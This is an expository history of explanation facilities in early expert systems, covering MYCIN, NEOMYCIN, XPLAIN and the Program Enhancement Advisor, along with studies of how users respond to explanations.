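| Strategy | When working out which diseases are possible, consider factors that widen the range. |
| Structure | A patient taking steroids is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences. In bacterial meningitis, weakened defences suggest unusual organisms, including gram-negative rods. |
| Inference rule | If the patient takes steroids, suspect gram-negative rods. |
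| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

MYCIN contained only the inference rule, and its version named three bacteria. Its rules did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

A program can follow the general advice to consider unusual causes only if the structural layer records which causes are unusual. This layer also shows what separate rules have in common. Another MYCIN rule treats a very low white blood cell count as evidence for the same three bacteria. A low count is also a sign of weakened defences, so a student who knows this can learn one pattern instead of two unrelated lists.

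The missing layers limited what a user could learn from WHY. In one consultation, question 23 is whether the patient is a compromised host. The user types WHY three times and learns that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and that Rule 543 requires that information. When the user then answers no to question 23, MYCIN concludes without asking that the patient has not received corticosteroids. A broad question can spare the user several narrower ones, which is a good reason to ask it first, but this reason appears in none of the three answers.

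### Reasons for the order of questions

Before MYCIN considered steroids, it established that the infection was meningitis and then that the meningitis was bacterial. If a student asked why it followed that order, a teacher would answer that bacterial meningitis is one kind of meningitis, and that settling the general category first saves work. MYCIN could not give that answer. It tested the conditions in the order the rule's author had written them, and it had no record that bacterial meningitis was a kind of meningitis.

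Clancey had to reconstruct the larger plan by tracing the order in which MYCIN reached its decisions. The program first determines whether there is an infection and what kind it is. It then checks whether the laboratory cultures are contaminated, whether any growth is significant and which organism is growing. After that, it considers organisms that the laboratory has not found, determining in turn whether the patient has meningitis, whether it is bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover. A student could learn from this reasonable plan, but MYCIN could not describe it.

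MYCIN considered some questions in an order that had no medical reason. When several rules could help with the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, so MYCIN considered alcoholism first. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "completely arbitrary". If a user asked why alcoholism came first, a faithful explanation would be that its rule had the lower number. A medical reason might sound better, but it would have been invented afterwards.

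The effect was visible in one printed consultation, in which MYCIN asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concern *Diplococcus*, but three questions about other things come between them. A physician would normally group questions around a suspected disease. A student who copied MYCIN would learn a set of useful questions but not how to choose the next one.

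### NEOMYCIN's separate diagnostic procedure

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) describe a new program meant to correct this. They separated the kinds of knowledge that MYCIN had mixed together in its rules. NEOMYCIN has a classification of diseases, a network of causes, and separate rules for facts, for example that a child is unlikely to be an alcoholic. Its general procedure for diagnosis is written as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge.

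Davis had experimented with meta-rules in MYCIN, but his examples named particular diseases and organisms. Under one of them, the program should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods when the infection was a pelvic abscess. Enterobacteriaceae cause such infections more often, so this order follows the general principle of considering common causes first. Because the principle was not written into the meta-rule, another disease would need a new meta-rule, and a student would see only a collection of examples.

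NEOMYCIN's meta-rules contain no medical terms. One of them amounts to "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and follows a similar meta-rule for common causes. When the program considers bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes in its classification and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. It adds these to its list of possible diagnoses, which physicians call the differential, and investigates them in turn. For another disease, the same meta-rule would retrieve other causes.

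NEOMYCIN also had to do a job that MYCIN had left to its user. A physician who consulted MYCIN had already suspected meningitis and ordered the laboratory tests. NEOMYCIN starts earlier, with a complaint such as a headache, and has to consider other explanations. MYCIN could work down from the most general category through every disease in its small set, but NEOMYCIN has too many diseases to check that way. Instead, a few symptoms may suggest a disease in the middle of the classification, and the program then considers more general alternatives before particular causes.

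In a sample consultation, the patient is a four-year-old boy with double vision. This suggests meningitis, so NEOMYCIN asks how long he has had abnormal neurological signs. The answer, 13 days, points to chronic meningitis. Double vision also suggests raised pressure in the brain, which could come from a mass such as an abscess. NEOMYCIN compares the two possibilities. Both are chronic infections of the central nervous system, but only an abscess is confined to one place. When two diagnoses differ in a feature like this, a meta-rule makes the program ask a question that separates them. It therefore asks about signs of damage to a particular part of the brain, and the boy has none.

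Clancey and Letsinger reported that preliminary runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions. Their sample case used a simple version, with only one or two rules to establish each diagnosis, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well the program performs. The reorganisation also took many hours of work with the people who originally wrote MYCIN's rules, to establish what the different parts of each rule were for.

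### Explanations of strategy

Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe how NEOMYCIN answers WHY and HOW by referring to this procedure. The procedure then had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 meta-rules for carrying them out. A meta-rule has a condition and an action, and the action may start another task. WHY gives the task that led to a question and the condition that made it relevant. HOW lists the steps the program has taken, the step it is taking now and sometimes what it will do next.

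The example patient is Mary, a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. It answers that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received and develop the differential diagnosis, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. If the user types WHY again, it answers that it is doing this to consider recent findings thoroughly. The user can also type ABSTRACT to see the general principle, which is the first explanation without any mention of headaches.

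In NEOMYCIN, one task can produce different explanations because it can use different meta-rules. When the program asks whether Mary has a fever, it explains that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. It later asks about granulomas, small areas of inflammation, because they make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions come from the task of testing a hypothesis. Whenever a task runs, the program records which hypothesis it is testing and which meta-rule succeeded. It uses this record to fill in a general English phrase, so its explanations are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's.

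Some of NEOMYCIN's explanations had no equivalent in MYCIN. At question 17, NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has been in hospital recently. Its answer to WHY is that it is looking generally into her past medical history to round out the information, and that there are useful general questions it has not yet asked. No particular disease prompted the question. MYCIN asked for a fact only when a rule needed it, so its explanation would have had to name a rule.

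Hasling and colleagues list three things NEOMYCIN could not yet explain to a user about its own strategy: why a meta-rule had failed, why the meta-rules were in a particular order, and what justified them. For example, Clancey notes that some meta-rules were ordered so that the program would consider alternatives at the same level before more specific causes. This preference existed only in their order, just as MYCIN's strategy had existed only in the order of conditions in its rules.

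Support also remained a problem. A user who asked about fever learned that it was strongly associated with infection, but not how an infection causes fever. Clancey and Letsinger had included causal justifications in their design, but the project concentrated on strategy and structure. Clancey called explanations of support a "bottomless pit", but thought a careful study might cover most of the strategy and structure. William Swartout's XPLAIN, from the same period, addressed the problem by recording the reasons for decisions made while a program was being written.

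There is little evidence about how much the strategic explanations helped people. Hasling and colleagues mention trials in which users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy. They give no numbers and do not compare students who received these explanations with students who did not.

### Whether experts have such reasons

Adding justifications to a program is harder when experts do not already have them, which Clancey found was often the case. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Some did answer, but so slowly and tentatively that they did not seem to be describing steps they normally took. Clancey concluded that many rules were shortcuts developed through experience, and that an expert might never have learned the full causal explanation.

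If this is right, a rule without a justification may describe an expert's ordinary thinking quite accurately. A student still needs the justification to understand and remember the rule, and an expert may need it in an unusual case. Clancey gives the example of *Coccidioides* meningitis, which people normally caught in the San Joaquin Valley but which appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after winds carried the organism there. A physician who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of these cases, which are not covered by a rule based only on whether the patient has visited the Valley.

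Some experts can describe their strategy better than the reasons behind their rules. Clancey and Letsinger recorded Timothy Beckett, a Stanford physician with a reputation as a good teacher, as he taught medical students. He told one student to ask a couple of general questions that might open up other areas, "rather than zeroing in". Much of his advice used few or no medical terms, which made it a good model for NEOMYCIN's meta-rules. His best student followed the same procedure. But Beckett was unusually articulate, and Clancey did not claim that physicians consciously use such general statements or even realise the patterns exist.

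Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that people rely on explicit rules as beginners and gradually stop using them. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without working anything out. Experts asked for their rules may fall back on what they learned as beginners, so a program built from their answers will be competent but not expert. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he did not need to reason consciously to play well, but it cannot show whether his brain was using rules he was unaware of.

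Knowledge engineers, the people who build expert systems, could reply that a program can perform well whether or not experts think in rules. MYCIN had done about as well as specialists on difficult meningitis cases. An expert who could not state a rule in advance could still point out a mistake in a particular case, which was how Davis's TEIRESIAS helped experts improve MYCIN. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed that a program could instead work out rules from examples of an expert's decisions. These replies are better evidence that a good program can be built than that its rules would contain the reasons a user wants.

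Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued that much of an expert's knowledge belongs to a community. In the 1970s, he studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. Published instructions alone were not enough, and the laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that computer programs seem more capable than they are because their users fill in what is missing. Clancey and Letsinger had noticed that MYCIN depended on its users in a similar way, since they had to know when to suspect meningitis and order the tests. Knowledge engineers could add some of this knowledge to a program, as NEOMYCIN showed, but Collins doubted that they could write down everything people learn by belonging to a community.

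In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), the anthropologist Diana Forsythe drew on fieldwork in American AI laboratories to describe how knowledge engineers treated knowledge as something experts had in their heads and could report in interviews. The engineers often relied on a single expert and rarely watched people at work, so they could miss habits and shared assumptions that nobody thought to mention. They defended their approach on practical grounds, saying that they were trying to build a working program, not to give a full account of human knowledge, and could correct its rules when it failed. But correcting failures only finds omissions that lead to a visible mistake. A rule can give the right advice for years without including the reason for it, as the tetracycline rule did.

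By 1993, Clancey shared much of this criticism. In his notes looking back on the earlier work, he compared knowledge engineers to priests who receive "The Word" from experts and pass it down as commandments. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought a more accurate title would be "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He also realised that, besides copying existing knowledge, the team had created new concepts and causal models while writing the rules.

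Clancey still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support was sound, but he no longer saw support, the justification for a rule, as objective evidence that the rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale, an account of why people chose one version of a rule or model over another, given how they had used the earlier one. People could produce any number of rationales for or against the same rule as circumstances changed. He therefore wanted students to learn where a classification of diseases came from, how experts disagreed about it and when it might mislead them. If he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students before building a tutor, and challenge them to find clinic patients whose cases it got wrong and explain why.

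## XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program's design

William Swartout tried to record a program's design rationale more than a decade before Clancey used the term in his 1993 notes. Swartout was a doctoral student at MIT, working on a program that advised physicians about digitalis, a heart drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) pointed out that the programmer knows the reasons for what a program does and uses them to decide what the code should do, but writes down only the code. The program works without the reasons, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

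### What the Digitalis Therapy Advisor could explain

Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but it is difficult to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are much more sensitive than others. Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, whose 1973 essay had influenced the MYCIN team, built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT to help physicians set the dose. The program started with a lower dose if the patient had a condition that made digitalis more dangerous, such as high blood calcium. After the patient had taken the drug, the physician consulted the program again, and it adjusted the dose based on the effects so far.

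Swartout later gave the Advisor an explanation facility that translated its code, and the record of each run, into English. Because the explanations came from the code, they always matched it, whereas explanations that a programmer writes separately can become wrong when the program changes. For calcium, the Advisor explained that if the level was above 10, or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons for a reduction. If a physician typed "why" when the program asked for the calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could not explain why calcium mattered, because the code did not contain the reason.

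The translation also included details that no physician needed. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the Advisor reported record-keeping steps such as adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another and adding it to a third. The important point was that the program was going to cut the dose by a third, but the explanation indicated this only by a factor of 0.67.

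In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the Advisor and ask their questions aloud. He answered the questions himself and recorded the sessions. One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was slightly lower than the user had expected. The Advisor could have answered this from its code. Another asked why it was reducing the dose temporarily. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the Advisor had no record of this reason. Another user did not understand the program's question about whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because the kidney function was abnormal but not changing. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so they show what kinds of questions people asked but not how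 common each kind was.

### Writing the program from its reasons

Swartout built a system called XPLAIN to supply the missing medical reasons. Instead of adding them to a finished program, he had the computer write the program from them and keep a record of how it did so. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes the two bodies of knowledge that a developer has to provide:

- **The domain model** contains facts and causes. Low potassium and high calcium, for example, both increase the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Extra digitalis does the same. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
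- **The domain principles** prescribe what to do, in general terms. One of them says to give less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that makes its harmful effects worse.

Swartout compared this division to medical school, where students spend two years learning facts in class and then two more learning procedures from experienced physicians.

XPLAIN's automatic programmer, which Swartout called the Writer, finishes the program before any physician uses it. The Writer begins with the goal of administering digitalis, finds a principle that applies, and uses it to replace the goal with more specific ones. It does the same for each of those until only basic operations such as multiplication are left. XPLAIN stores this process as a refinement tree, with the original goal at the top and the finished code at the bottom. The tree records how the program came to be written, which a rule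 trace does not.

### From a principle to a dose

The principle about harmful effects has three parts, shown here in simplified form:

- **Goal.** Anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale.** A finding causes a dangerous change in the patient, and more of the drug causes the same change.
- **Method.** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep the dose the same.

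This principle does not mention digitalis or calcium. To anticipate digitalis toxicity, the Writer searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. High calcium fits because both calcium and digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation by increasing automaticity. Low potassium and damage to the heart muscle fit for the same reason. The Writer then fills in the method for each finding, producing three pieces of code. One of them reduces the dose of digitalis if calcium is high.

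The Writer then has to work out what the program should do if a patient has more than one of these findings. If one finding causes the other, reducing the dose for both would count the same problem twice, so the Writer checks the domain model to rule this out. It also checks that the findings' effects are additive. Both conditions hold, so it puts the pieces of code in sequence and passes the dose from one to the next. Each piece multiplies the dose by a number less than one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

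In Swartout's example, a patient has a calcium level of 13, above the threshold of 11, but neither of the other findings. The program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If the patient also had low potassium, and the factor for potassium were also 0.8, the dose would fall to 0.16.

The same tree provides the explanations. When the program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why", XPLAIN puts together an answer from three places:

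| Part of the answer, paraphrased | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. | The goal above the current step in the tree |
| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. Extra digitalis also increases automaticity. | The domain rationale, filled in with facts from the domain model |
| If potassium is low, the program therefore reduces the dose. | The method, filled in for potassium |

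The program then asks about calcium, and the physician types "why" again. XPLAIN keeps track of what it has already explained, so this answer is shorter. It states that high calcium also increases automaticity and that, as with low potassium, the program will reduce the dose. The old Advisor's answer to the same question stopped at "sensitivity due to calcium". The new answer explains why calcium matters, so the physician can object if the reason does not apply to the patient.

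XPLAIN could also leave record-keeping steps out of its explanations. A developer could mark a step in a principle as a programming detail, and XPLAIN then omitted all the code that came from that step when it answered a physician. The routines that produced the English were otherwise much like those in the old Advisor, and Swartout attributed most of the improvement to the refinement tree.

These justifications are faithful because the program's behaviour depends on them. If a developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new program would no longer reduce the dose for high calcium. Clancey had proposed storing justifications alongside MYCIN's rules, but the program would not use them to diagnose, so a mistake in a justification could go unnoticed. A faithful justification can still be medically wrong, because if the domain model contained a false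 link, XPLAIN would write a program that acted on it and then cite it as the reason.

XPLAIN's explanations also lacked depth. Its model recorded that low potassium increases automaticity, but not how. The developer had to supply numerical constants, so XPLAIN could explain why it reduced the dose, but not why it reduced it by exactly a fifth. It also could not explain why a patient with two findings needed two reductions, even though the Writer had checked this. Swartout had treated these checks as programming details, but later acknowledged that some involved medical knowledge a physician might want to see.

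XPLAIN also could not tell a physician how much its advice mattered. For example, it might recommend at 11 p.m. that the patient take the next dose in three hours. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so the physician could give the dose earlier and let the patient sleep, but the program's explanation would not include this.

### The cost of writing the reasons down

Swartout originally planned to write the refinement tree by hand because he thought automatic programming would be too difficult. He changed his mind when he found that most of the work was in representing the knowledge. Once the computer had enough knowledge to explain the program properly, getting it to write the program was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general, but his evidence came from one unfinished program. XPLAIN had rewritten the parts of the Advisor that anticipated and assessed toxicity.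 The new version still lacked the parts that assessed whether the drug was helping, adjusted the dose accordingly and modelled how the body excretes digitalis.

Swartout argued that a computer trying to work out the reasons behind an existing program would need much the same facts and principles as XPLAIN to recognise what the code was for. He also argued that it might find several explanations for the same piece of code, with no way to tell which was right. The approach would, however, save people from having to rewrite the program.

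Writing down the reasons for the program's design exposed a medical error in one case. The old Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, like high calcium. When Swartout tried to fit it into the new domain model, he found that its effect did not add to the others in the way the principle required. He went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the patient excretes the drug. The old program's explanations had accurately described its faulty reasoning, but they had not made the mistake any easier to notice.

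Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project, funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Explanations in knowledge systems*, by Swartout, Paris and Moore, describes a general framework for building programs that can justify their actions, explain their problem-solving strategies and define their terms. Defining terms could help with questions like the one about "stable" kidney function. A novice may not know a term, and an expert may want to check that the program uses it as they do.

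*Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report by Paris, describes how the framework extended XPLAIN's approach. The framework represents principles as plans, each with a description of the goals it can achieve. For example, it can use a plan for diagnosing a faulty component to diagnose a particular faulty computer. If no plan matches a goal, the framework tries to restate the goal in an equivalent form. It might replace the goal of evaluating a patient's symptoms with a separate goal for each symptom. It records each of these steps so that it can explain them later.

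All this required a lot of knowledge. The project's main example, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested improvements to programs written in LISP. One suggestion was to replace the command SETQ with SETF, which can store a value in more kinds of places. A conventional expert system would need a single rule for this. Paris lists eleven facts from the Advisor's domain model, most of which bear on this suggestion. They include what each command can do, what counts as a variable, and the principle that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. The Advisor also needed plans for finding places to make the change. Much of this knowledge could be reused for other suggestions, but someone had to write it down before the Advisor could make any.

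Paris acknowledges that some programmers would disagree that SETF makes a program easier to maintain. The explanation is useful to them too, because it shows which assumption they disagree with, whereas they would have to guess if they saw only the rule.

Commercial developers mostly avoided this expense. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, reports that many general-purpose tools for building expert systems offered only minor variations on MYCIN's WHY and HOW. These tools had to work for any subject, and their designers had provided no way to collect the extra knowledge. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, adds that most of them explained the rules with text a developer had written in advance. Tong's own machine translation system similarly used a trace of each translation and prewritten descriptions of the grammar rules, and he left the deeper knowledge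 for later.

### Which explanations users accept

Swartout invited readers to compare XPLAIN's answers with those of the old Advisor, but he reported no test with physicians. Better evidence about justifications comes from an auditing experiment that compared them with traces and explanations of strategy.

Southwick compares three kinds of explanation for a car-repair program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter. The trace shows the rule connecting a spluttering engine with the filter. The strategic explanation is that the symptoms first suggested a problem in the fuel system. The justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

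Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, provided all three types in a simulated expert system for diagnostic auditing. In a laboratory, they measured how the explanations changed 20 practising auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. They found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable and that justifications were the most effective type at changing the auditors' attitudes towards the system. This is stronger evidence than Teach and Shortliffe's survey because the auditors were responding to actual explanations. But 20 people from one profession is a small sample, so the advantage of justifications might not hold for other users or systems.

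Ye and Johnson based the three types on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a general statement called a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. In the digitalis example, the claim is that the patient needs a lower dose and the data is a calcium level of 13. The warrant is that high calcium calls for a lower dose, and the backing is that calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity. A trace gives the data and the warrant, which is enough for users who accept the warrant, but those who doubt it also need the backing.

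A good justification is useful only if someone asks for it. In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed experiments and other studies, mostly of knowledge-based systems, to find out when users want explanations. They found that users want them when something seems wrong or unexpected, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Swartout's informal trials included examples of at least two of these situations. The user who asked about the target for digitalis had noticed an unexpectedly low number, and the one who asked about "stable" kidney function needed to know what the term meant before answering the program's question.

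Users may also give up on an explanation if it takes too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically if they don't get in the way, or putting them behind a link. They also recommend making explanations specific to the case. XPLAIN's answers were specific, but a physician had to interrupt the consultation and type "why" to see them, and type it again to see the reason for a more general step.

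None of this shows that justifications lead to better decisions. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, treat users' perceptions of a system, the quality of their judgement, their learning and how much they consult the explanations as separate effects. Ye and Johnson measured beliefs and attitudes. An auditor who becomes more confident in a conclusion has made a better judgement only if the conclusion is right. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify, but in those fields it is also particularly hard to find out whether users were right to be persuaded.

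Gregor and Benbasat found evidence that well-designed explanations can improve users' performance and learning. But performance can improve even if users get no better at recognising bad advice. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an auditor working alone is right in 70. If the explanations persuade the auditor to accept every recommendation, the auditor's score will rise to 90, but they will also accept all ten of the program's mistakes. To find out whether explanations help people recognise bad advice, researchers would have to include some wrong recommendations and count how often users reject them. Southwick similarly proposed that a good explanation should leave the user able to act on the program's conclusion or refute it. He warned that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to argue against it.

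The early experiments also tested only part of what an explanation facility does. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues note that most earlier studies used simulated systems, which generally gave explanations only after making a recommendation. Such studies reveal little about the questions physicians could ask MYCIN and XPLAIN during a consultation, when they could still correct an answer or question a rule before the program gave its advice.

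## The Program Enhancement Advisor and follow-up questions

Even a good answer to "why?" may not satisfy a user, who may not know a word in it, may disagree with it, or may have meant something else by the question. Moore and Swartout (1989) pointed out in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* that the expert systems of the time could not clarify a misunderstood explanation, elaborate on it, or answer a follow-up question in the context of the dialogue. MYCIN, for example, treated each question in English as if it were the first. Members of the MYCIN team tried to make the first answer fit the listener better. Moore, Swartout and Paris instead built a program that could give another answer when its first one failed.

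### Fitting the answer to the listener

The teaching program GUIDON kept a model of what each student knew. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says this work interested the team in using such a model to choose explanations, and Jerold Wallis began building a prototype in 1980. MYCIN already let a physician add a number to WHY to get a longer or shorter summary. But Wallis and Shortliffe report in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that people seldom used this feature because they had to choose the number themselves. The two researchers wanted the program to determine when a summary was appropriate.

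Their prototype stored medical knowledge as chains of causes and effects. Each concept in a chain had one score for complexity and another for importance, since equally complex concepts can differ in importance. The biochemistry of hormones matters little for understanding hormone disorders, but equally complex biochemistry is essential for understanding glycogen storage diseases, in which the body cannot handle its stored sugar properly.

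The user rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity ranged from the user's level to two points above it. Simpler concepts were probably obvious to the user, and more complex ones were probably too detailed. The program always mentioned the first and last concepts in the chain, as well as any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's level. If the user asked for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rose by another two points.

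Wallis and Shortliffe illustrate this with a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium, can cause kidney stones. The last three columns show which concepts the program mentioned to different users.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
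| More cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule in cells | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | | | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | yes | yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A user at level 3 learns that the overactive glands cause high blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. The program replaces the four rules that connect the glands to blood calcium with a single statement. For a user at level 6, high blood calcium is too simple to mention, but its importance of 8 is just enough to keep it in. At level 7, by the same criteria, the answer would omit both bone breakdown and blood calcium and go straight from osteoclasts to calcium in the urine. An expert could probably fill this gap, but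 a user who had rated themselves one point too high might not be able to.

Rules had complexity scores too, because a complicated process can link two simple concepts. For these rules, the program could add a short text that a developer had written about the process. In one printed example, the user asks why extra bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus implies that the fetus's red blood cells are being destroyed. Bilirubin is a substance released when red blood cells break down, and the program first uses its stored text to explain how it gets from the fetus's blood into the fluid. The program adds that reasoning back from the bilirubin to its cause is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis, a test in which a doctor removes some of the fluid with a needle. It finds these alternatives by looking up other rules with the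 same effect. The answer gives reasons for the doubt, which MYCIN would have expressed as a number.

The scores still came from whoever entered the medical knowledge, and the user's level was a single number for the whole subject. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested that the program could keep separate levels for different topics and adjust them as the user asked questions. For example, a physician who knew the detailed biochemistry of one gland probably knew that of others. Wallis and Shortliffe left this for later, along with dialogue and understanding English, so users had to type their questions in a fixed format. A user who did not understand an answer could ask for more steps in the chain, but not for an example or a rewording.

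### A plan for each answer

The Program Enhancement Advisor, or PEA, suggests improvements to LISP programs. The user supplies a program and chooses what to improve, such as its readability or maintainability. PEA analyzes only the style of the code, not its purpose. After each suggestion, the user can ask questions.

A component called the text planner decides how to answer. Moore and Paris, in *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues*, describe how it begins with a communicative goal, which is a change it should bring about in the user. The user might come to want to make a replacement, for example, or come to know what a term means. The planner then searches for an operator, a small recipe for achieving a goal of that kind. Each operator has up to four parts:

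- **Effect.** What the operator achieves.
- **Constraints.** What must be true before the planner can use it.
- **Nucleus.** The most essential thing to say or achieve.
- **Satellites.** Further goals that may help, some of them optional.

The operator for recommending an action has the effect of making the user want to carry it out. Its nucleus is to recommend the action, and its two optional satellites are to persuade the user and to make sure the user can do it. Each satellite is a goal, so the planner must find another operator for it. The planner continues until it reaches basic acts such as informing, recommending or asking, which a separate program called Penman turns into English sentences.

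Several operators may serve the same goal. For example, the planner can describe a concept by giving its class and attributes, by drawing an analogy or by giving examples. It chooses an operator based on what the user is thought to know, what has come up in the conversation and how specific each operator is. It also favors operators that require no assumptions about the user. When the answer is complete, the planner stores the whole plan, including the purpose of each part, the assumptions it made and the operators it could have used instead.

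Earlier text generators did not keep all this information. Kathleen McKeown's program used schemas, which are standard patterns for arranging a text, such as a definition followed by an example. Moore and Paris note that a schema could produce the same first answer as their planner. But the schema did not record what each sentence was meant to achieve, so the program could not identify which part had failed if the user was confused. Paris calls the stored plan the design rationale of the explanation, and considers it as important to record as the design rationale of the expert system.

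### From "Why?" to "Huh?"

Paris presents an exchange in which a user wants to make a program easier to maintain. PEA recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF in a line that stores the number 1 in the variable x. It doesn't give a reason, because the planner has skipped both optional satellites and waits for the user's reaction.

The user types "Why?", so the planner now has the goal of persuading the user. The operator it finds requires the replacement to be a step towards something the user wants. The planner searches the record of how PEA was designed and finds six goals that the replacement serves, from the most specific to the most general:

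1. Apply the change from SETQ to SETF.
2. Apply local changes that replace a command with a more general one.
3. Apply local changes that make the program easier to maintain.
4. Apply any changes that make the program easier to maintain.
5. Make the program easier to maintain.
6. Improve the program.

A local change is one that PEA can decide on by looking at a single expression. The user has asked for a program that is easier to maintain, so the planner can infer that they share the last two goals. It could use one of the first four goals only by assuming that the user shared it too. Of the two goals known to be shared, the planner chooses the more specific, to avoid repeating what the user already knows. PEA answers that it is trying to make the program easier to maintain by applying changes that do so, and that replacing SETQ with SETF is one of them.

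This answer is accurate, but it tells the user almost nothing, because they chose the goal themselves a moment earlier. They type "Why?" again. They could be asking why this replacement makes a program easier to maintain, why PEA is using this method, or why it is trying to make the program easier to maintain. MYCIN would have answered the last question, because its WHY always moved up to the next goal. PEA checks the stored plan, finds that it last mentioned that the replacement helps with maintenance, and interprets the question as being about that. Paris writes that most people would understand the question this way, though she gives no figures.

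PEA therefore explains that a change makes a program easier to maintain if the new command has a more general use than the old one. SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", but SETQ can assign one only to a simple variable. The user needed this reason but had to ask two questions to get it.

The user now asks what a generalized variable is. PEA begins with simple variables, which are storage locations named by symbols, and extends the idea to locations named by an accessor function, which retrieves a stored value. The user replies "Huh?"

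In that reply, the user does not mention a topic or say what was unclear. The planner finds in its record that the last answer used a definition to try to teach the user a concept. Since that did not work, it keeps the goal but gives examples instead, telling the user that the *car* and *cdr* of a *cons* (the two parts of the basic pair from which LISP builds lists) are both generalized variables.

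Without a record, the planner might have repeated the definition. If it had recorded only the overall goal of persuading the user to make the replacement, it would have had to find a new argument, even though the user was confused about only one term.

The planner could also give more of the reason at the start. In another exchange, printed by Moore and Paris, PEA recommends the same replacement and immediately explains how SETF differs from SETQ. The two commands differ in many ways, but the operator selects only differences that matter for the user's goal, so PEA gives a simple contrastive explanation, comparing how generally each can be used. The planner also consults its model of the user, which records that the user can make replacements but does not know the term "generalized variable". It therefore omits instructions for making the change and defines the term. The user asks about the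 term anyway, and PEA gives examples.

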